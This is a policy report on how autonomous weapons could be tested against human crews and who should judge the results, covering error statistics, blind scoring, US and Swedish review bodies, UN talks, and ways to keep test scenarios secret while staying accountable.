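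Failing a weapon for a single grave error makes longer tests harder to pass. A weapon that makes a grave error in one scene out of 10,000 has about a 3% chance of failing a test of 300 scenes and a 26% chance of failing one of 3,000. Manufacturers would therefore ask for short tests, which are the least informative. Human crews might fail too. If they make grave errors in one scene out of 1,000, an army that rejected the weapon for one such error would be choosing people who make ten times as many.

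A better rule is to set the number of trials in advance and suspend approval after any grave error. Engineers would then have to find and fix the cause, and the weapon would have to pass a full test on new scenes. If the engineers couldn't explain the error, the army should reject the weapon for that use, because no one would know which other scenes might trigger the same mistake.

A weapon can also be weak in one kind of scene without making a single spectacular mistake. Large weaknesses are fairly easy to find. If the weapon attacks in 30% of surrender scenes and the crews in 5%, about 35 independent scenes each are enough to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Showing that a weapon is safe takes more scenes, because even 300 surrender scenes with no false attacks show only, with 95% confidence, that its false-attack rate in such scenes is below 1%.

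Testers who check enough subgroups will find one that looks weak by chance. If a weapon is exactly as good as the crews in 20 kinds of scene, and the testers compare each at the 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one comparison will show a significant difference. So they should name a few critical subgroups in advance, such as surrenders, ambulances and refugee columns, and give each its own pass mark and enough trials to check it. If another subgroup looks bad, they can run new trials on it before deciding.

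Engineers can sometimes reduce the worst errors by accepting a slightly worse average, an approach the Department of Defense guidebook describes as robust machine learning. Suppose one version of the weapon makes false attacks in 1% of scenes overall but in 20% of surrenders, while another makes them in 1.3% of scenes overall but in only 1% of surrenders. If the pass mark covered only the average, the manufacturer would have a strong incentive to submit the first version.

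## Who would judge the results

However carefully the army sets the farmland weapon's pass mark, somebody still has to run the test and act on the result. That work consists of four jobs:

1. Writing the scenarios, which determines what the weapon and the crews will face.
2. Fixing the answer key, which determines what counts as an error.
3. Scoring the decisions against the key.
4. Deciding whether the army may use the weapon, and within what limits.

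One office could do all four jobs, but each job gives whoever does it a chance to skew the result. An officer who knows that the weapon confuses combine harvesters with tanks could leave harvest time out of the scenarios. A lawyer who has seen what the weapon did in a disputed scene could label the scene so that the weapon's choice counts as correct. The jobs also need people with different knowledge. Local farmers know what turns up in a field, lawyers know the rules on civilian drivers, and statisticians know how much 2,400 trials can prove. Someone a parliament can question, such as a minister, should make the final decision.

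Dividing the work can leave gaps. The scenario writers may assume that the lawyers will ask for surrender scenes, while the lawyers assume that the scenes are already included. Somebody with no stake in the purchase should read the whole plan before the trials begin. After that, nobody should change the scenarios or the key without recording the reason.

### Scoring without knowing who decided

In blind scoring, the scorers don't know whether a person or a machine made each decision. Blinding matters little when the testers staged the scenario, because a computer can often check each decision against an answer key. But people still have to decide whether a flawed trial should count and whether a mistaken attack was reasonable.

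Discarding flawed trials can change the result a lot. Suppose the weapon and the crews each make 48 false attacks in 2,400 scenes, a rate of 2%. Officials then review the weapon's errors and discard 18 because of a loose cable or a camera fault. The weapon's rate falls to about 1.3%, while the crews' rate stays at 2% because nobody reviewed their errors. Whoever decides whether to discard a trial should see the equipment records but not the weapon's or crew's decision or its outcome. A fault in the testers' equipment is a good reason to discard a trial, but a fault in the weapon's camera usually isn't, because cameras fail in war too.

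Reviewers who judge whether an attack was reasonable need to see the scene, the information supplied and the decision. To hide whether a human or a machine decided, testers can write up every decision in the same form, leaving out the crew's radio chatter and the weapon's numerical scores. Timing is harder to hide, because a decision made in a tenth of a second obviously came from a machine, but reviewers have to know whether, for example, a bus had passed the targeted tank before the shot. Testers could show the scene at the moment of firing without saying how long the decision took. Reviewers then couldn't tell if the shot was fired after one second when 40 were available, which may be careless.

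Testers can check whether the disguise worked by asking reviewers to guess whether a human or the weapon made each decision. If half of 200 decisions came from the weapon, guessing at random would usually produce between 86 and 114 correct answers. Reviewers who got 140 right could evidently often tell the difference. They may have noticed that the weapon makes odd mistakes, such as attacking a haystack. Testers should keep those mistakes in the test, even if that makes the scoring less blind, and check whether reviewers were harsher on decisions they attributed to the weapon.

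The official who decides whether to use the weapon needs to know which results came from it, because a machine's errors may all have the same cause. Engineers may be able to fix that cause, or it could lead to a massacre.

### What each candidate can see

At least seven kinds of organisation could take on some of this work.

| Candidate | What it can see | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Code, training data and past failures | Its owners and customers |
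| The armed service | Missions, crews and combat experience | Its own chiefs and the defence minister |
| A separate government test office | Test plans and results, including secret ones | The defence minister and sometimes the legislature |
| Military lawyers | Whatever the service and the testers give them | Commanders or the defence minister |
| An outside laboratory | Whatever its contract allows | Whoever pays it |
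| Allied states | Whatever the weapon's owner will share | Their own governments |
| An international body | Whatever its members will share | All its members, including possible enemies |

The maker knows the weapon best and has the most to gain from a pass. It can tell testers which scenes the weapon got wrong during development and which footage it trained on, so that they can keep that footage out of the test. But it shouldn't choose what the test measures. A set of requirements can leave out a weapon's main purpose. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2015) warned that, in an extreme case, a contractor could meet every key requirement for the P-8, a submarine-hunting aircraft, with a plane that could not find or sink a submarine. The requirements covered such things as reliability, radios and how far the plane could carry its weapons.

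In that example, the government wrote the requirements. A company that wrote its own could tailor them to what its weapon did well. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) warns of a similar shift in AI generally, with providers increasingly setting the standards for measuring their own systems.

The armed service knows the mission, and it has to supply the crews for the human benchmark. Officers whose careers depend on the weapon have a reason to send weak crews. If the weapon would replace drone crews, their commanders may instead send the best ones, hoping that the machine loses. Another office could avoid both problems by drawing the crews at random from everyone qualified.

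A separate test office could judge the results, because it neither built the weapon nor asked for it, and its staff can work with secret data. But the minister who wants the weapon may also control the office's budget.

Military lawyers are the obvious choice to settle questions of legal status, although they may disagree with one another. They usually depend on other people's data, and a lawyer who receives only an average false-attack rate wouldn't know if the weapon had attacked a third of the people who surrendered. *Conducting Article 36 Legal Reviews for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cochrane, 2020) quotes the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's description of weapons reviews as national procedures "beyond any kind of international oversight". There is no standard method either, so a review can be rigorous in one country and a formality in another, and outsiders may be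 unable to tell which.

An outside laboratory can provide statisticians and engineers whom an army lacks. But it will also want the next contract, and a maker that chooses its own laboratory can try several and report only the best result. Suppose a bad weapon has a 20% chance of passing at any one laboratory. If the maker tries five, the chance of at least one pass is about 67%. The government should therefore assign the laboratory and require it to register each test before running it, so that nobody can hide a failed test.

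Allies could write scenarios that neither the maker nor the army has seen, and the army could do the same for them. They already share some secrets, and British and Canadian personnel took part in the DASH-3 experiment. Sharing would also save money. Cochrane puts testing at about a third of the $9.39 billion American drone budget for 2018, though that share may be too high because American budgets often group testing with research and development. But an ally has its own interests. It may sell a rival weapon, or depend too heavily on the army's protection to fail a project the army favours. Allies also train their soldiers to different standards of certainty, so they would first have to agree whose orders the answer key should follow.

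An international body would have the strongest claim to speak for civilians on both sides, but it would also be the hardest to trust with secret scenes, because its experts might come from countries the weapon is meant to be used against. It could more easily publish a common method, sample scenes and rules for reporting results, and leave the secret trials to others.

For the farmland weapon, the test office could write most of the scenarios and an ally the rest. Lawyers from both countries would label the disputed scenes, and a laboratory chosen by the test office would score the decisions. The minister would then approve or reject the weapon and sign a statement of the reasons.

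### How the United States does it

American testing is already divided, though in a different way. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says that developmental testing checks whether a system can meet its design requirements, while operational testing checks whether it does the job the armed forces want it for. If the farmland weapon had to recognise a tank at two kilometres, developmental testers would check whether it could. Operational testers would check whether a unit could use the weapon to stop tanks.

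The law defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of equipment for use "by typical military users" (quoted in DOT&E, 2012). DOT&E adds that a weapon sitting in a motor pool has no mission, so testers must ask what a unit equipped with it can accomplish. They could compare the autonomous weapon with people by testing the same unit with and without it, though the definition doesn't require this.

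The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing, treats the removal of human operators as a new challenge and calls for iterative evaluation as a system's capabilities grow. Judges would therefore need to keep assessing such a system rather than give a single verdict.

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, requires realistic developmental and operational tests that include possible enemy action. It also requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research and engineering in the first review and the head of acquisition in the second.

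These officials can see secret results and consult lawyers and testers. But they all work for the department that wants the weapon, and one of them, the head of acquisition, is responsible for buying weapons. The directive doesn't set a benchmark based on human performance or a maximum false-attack rate. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which concerns people's control over the weapon. A weapon could meet that standard and still be worse at choosing targets than the crews it replaced.

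In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive, due by the end of September. In early December it was unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon had issued a new version. An update could add a comparison with people or loosen the senior review.

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, is the closest thing the United States has to an independent judge. The Senate must confirm its director, who reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. For major weapons programmes, the director must approve the operational test plan, and full production can't begin until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon was effective. The law also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in these tests, except in roles they would have in combat.

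The director can't veto a weapon, however, and the secretary may buy one that failed its tests once the report is in. Cheap drone programs may also be too small for these rules to apply automatically, so the office has to choose to oversee them. It has had fewer people to do this since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. His order couldn't repeal the office's legal powers, but the office needs analysts to find the weak points in a test plan.

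DOT&E was short of testing resources as well as staff. In its report for fiscal year 2024, the office had already warned that a lack of these resources was hurting its ability to do its legally required job, and that laboratories and ranges did not adequately represent current or future threats. With fewer staff and the same ranges, it will probably have to rely more on tests that the services and manufacturers run themselves.

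### A standing panel in Sweden

Cochrane, citing a 2006 source, names eight states with procedures for legal reviews. One of them, Sweden, assigns the reviews to a standing delegation with legal, military, medical and technical expertise. A 2007 government ordinance requires Swedish defence agencies to report new weapons projects to the delegation. If a weapon doesn't comply with international law, the delegation urges the agency to change the design, consider another weapon or limit how the armed forces may use it.

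A mixed panel has an advantage over a lawyer working alone. An engineer can ask whether simulated surrenders look like real ones, and a doctor can say what a badly wounded man might do with his hands. The option of limiting use also suits a weapon that passed its trials in farmland but not in villages. But the delegation conducts legal reviews, so it would still need a laboratory or test office to run the thousands of trials comparing an autonomous weapon with human crews.

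### What the UN talks settled

The talks in Geneva have produced no international judge. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument and gave themselves until 2028 to do it. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement.

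Under the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft behind these talks, states "should" carry out legal reviews and test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use. They should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, and try to reduce bias in the data. The draft encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It does not call for comparing the weapons with people or for an outside judge.

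In January 2026, participants in a consultation pointed out that earlier wording on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked for the section on review and testing to become the basis for legal rules. The campaign also objected to a phrase that presented these measures as additions to states' legal obligations, because Article 36 already requires its parties to review new weapons.

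The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July draft that restored some of the missing wording. The draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The word "adequately" lets each state set its own threshold. One army could reject a weapon with a false-attack rate of 2% while another accepted a rate of 6%, and both could say they had followed the text. A human benchmark would give the word a more definite meaning.

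Delegates changed the text again in the last days before the group adopted it on 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair told them he had amended one paragraph because an understanding is "difficult to ensure". The new wording required only that the matter could be understood. He had also adjusted several paragraphs to reflect states' differing legal obligations.

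Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that each state would conduct the legal reviews according to its own obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, the United Nations transcript shows. An outside judge could still test the weapon without the source code by counting what it attacks. But without a list of the training data, the judge couldn't be sure that the weapon hadn't been trained on the test scenes.

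At a later meeting, Russia argued that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, while Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. For now, states still follow their own approaches, so any state that wants outsiders to judge its test results will have to invite them.

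The adopted definition also makes judging harder, because it describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the weapon that strikes it may change from one attack to the next. A network with 10 sensors, 4 analysis programs and 5 weapons can form 200 different chains of sensor, program and weapon. The parts of a chain may come from different makers or belong to different services, each of which has tested only its own. An army would need one body to test whole chains, and commanders would have to avoid untested ones.

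### Secrecy

If the testers publish their scenarios, developers can tune the weapon to them and enemies can look for situations the tests leave out. But if they publish nothing, the public has to trust an organisation that may want the weapon to pass. Several arrangements could reduce this problem, though none removes it.

The first is a sealed scenario bank. Before the test, a computer combines each scene and its correct answer with random data and turns them into a short string of characters, called a hash. The testers publish the hashes. Changing a single pixel in a scene changes its hash, and with the random data included, nobody can practically work out the scene from the hash. After the test, inspectors with security clearance can recompute the hashes to check that nobody has swapped a scene or changed an answer.

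The inspectors need to check only a random sample of the scenes. If the testers had altered 5% of a large bank, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered scene. For trials on a range, the testers can seal the written plan in advance, but not what the actors will do on the day. The seal shows only that the scenes stayed the same, so a bank with no surrenders would still pass the inspection.

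Testers regularly replace some of their scenes, so they could publish the retired ones. Outsiders could then judge whether the scenes were realistic and the answers right. Enemies would also learn from them, so testers would have to hold back scenes that exposed a weakness not yet fixed.

Alternatively, the army could publish the method and classify most of the results. It could announce the conditions covered, the number of independent situations, how crews are chosen, the pass mark and the rules for discarding trials. CNAS recommends that test plans specify when and how far testers will use simulation, and how they will validate it. Publishing these details would give an enemy little help, and it would stop the army from changing the rules after seeing the scores.

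Some results are also more dangerous to publish than others. An enemy who learned that the weapon missed 40% of tanks in fog would move tanks in fog. The overall false-attack rate would be much less useful to him and much more useful to civilians. Detailed false-attack rates fall in between, because fighters who knew that the weapon never attacked milk lorries might start driving them. For surrendering soldiers and ambulances, the army could announce whether the weapon met a stated limit, such as false attacks in fewer than 1% of scenes, because enemies already know that attacking them is forbidden.

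The P-8 warning is a useful precedent. DOT&E publicly explained how the aircraft's requirements could fail to measure its main job, without revealing how a submarine could evade it.

A third arrangement puts outside assessors inside the organisation, where they can see what the public can't. Two AI companies tried this in 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work on site. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announces agreements with four outside groups. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

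People disagree about whether such arrangements provide real oversight. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will. One concern is that assessors may soften their criticism to keep their access, which the company grants and could decline to renew. Assessors who work beside the same colleagues for years may also come to share their assumptions.

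Both problems could be worse in a defence ministry, which can cancel an assessor's security clearance and classify far more than a company can redact. An assessor who thought a weapon was dangerous might be unable to tell anyone why without breaking the law. The legislature could therefore appoint the assessors for fixed terms and have the sole power to remove them. The ministry could be allowed to redact technical details from their public report, but not the verdict, and a committee with clearance would receive the full version. Its members could then compare the two versions to check whether the ministry had redacted details to keep a weakness secret from the enemy or to avoid embarrassment in front of voters.
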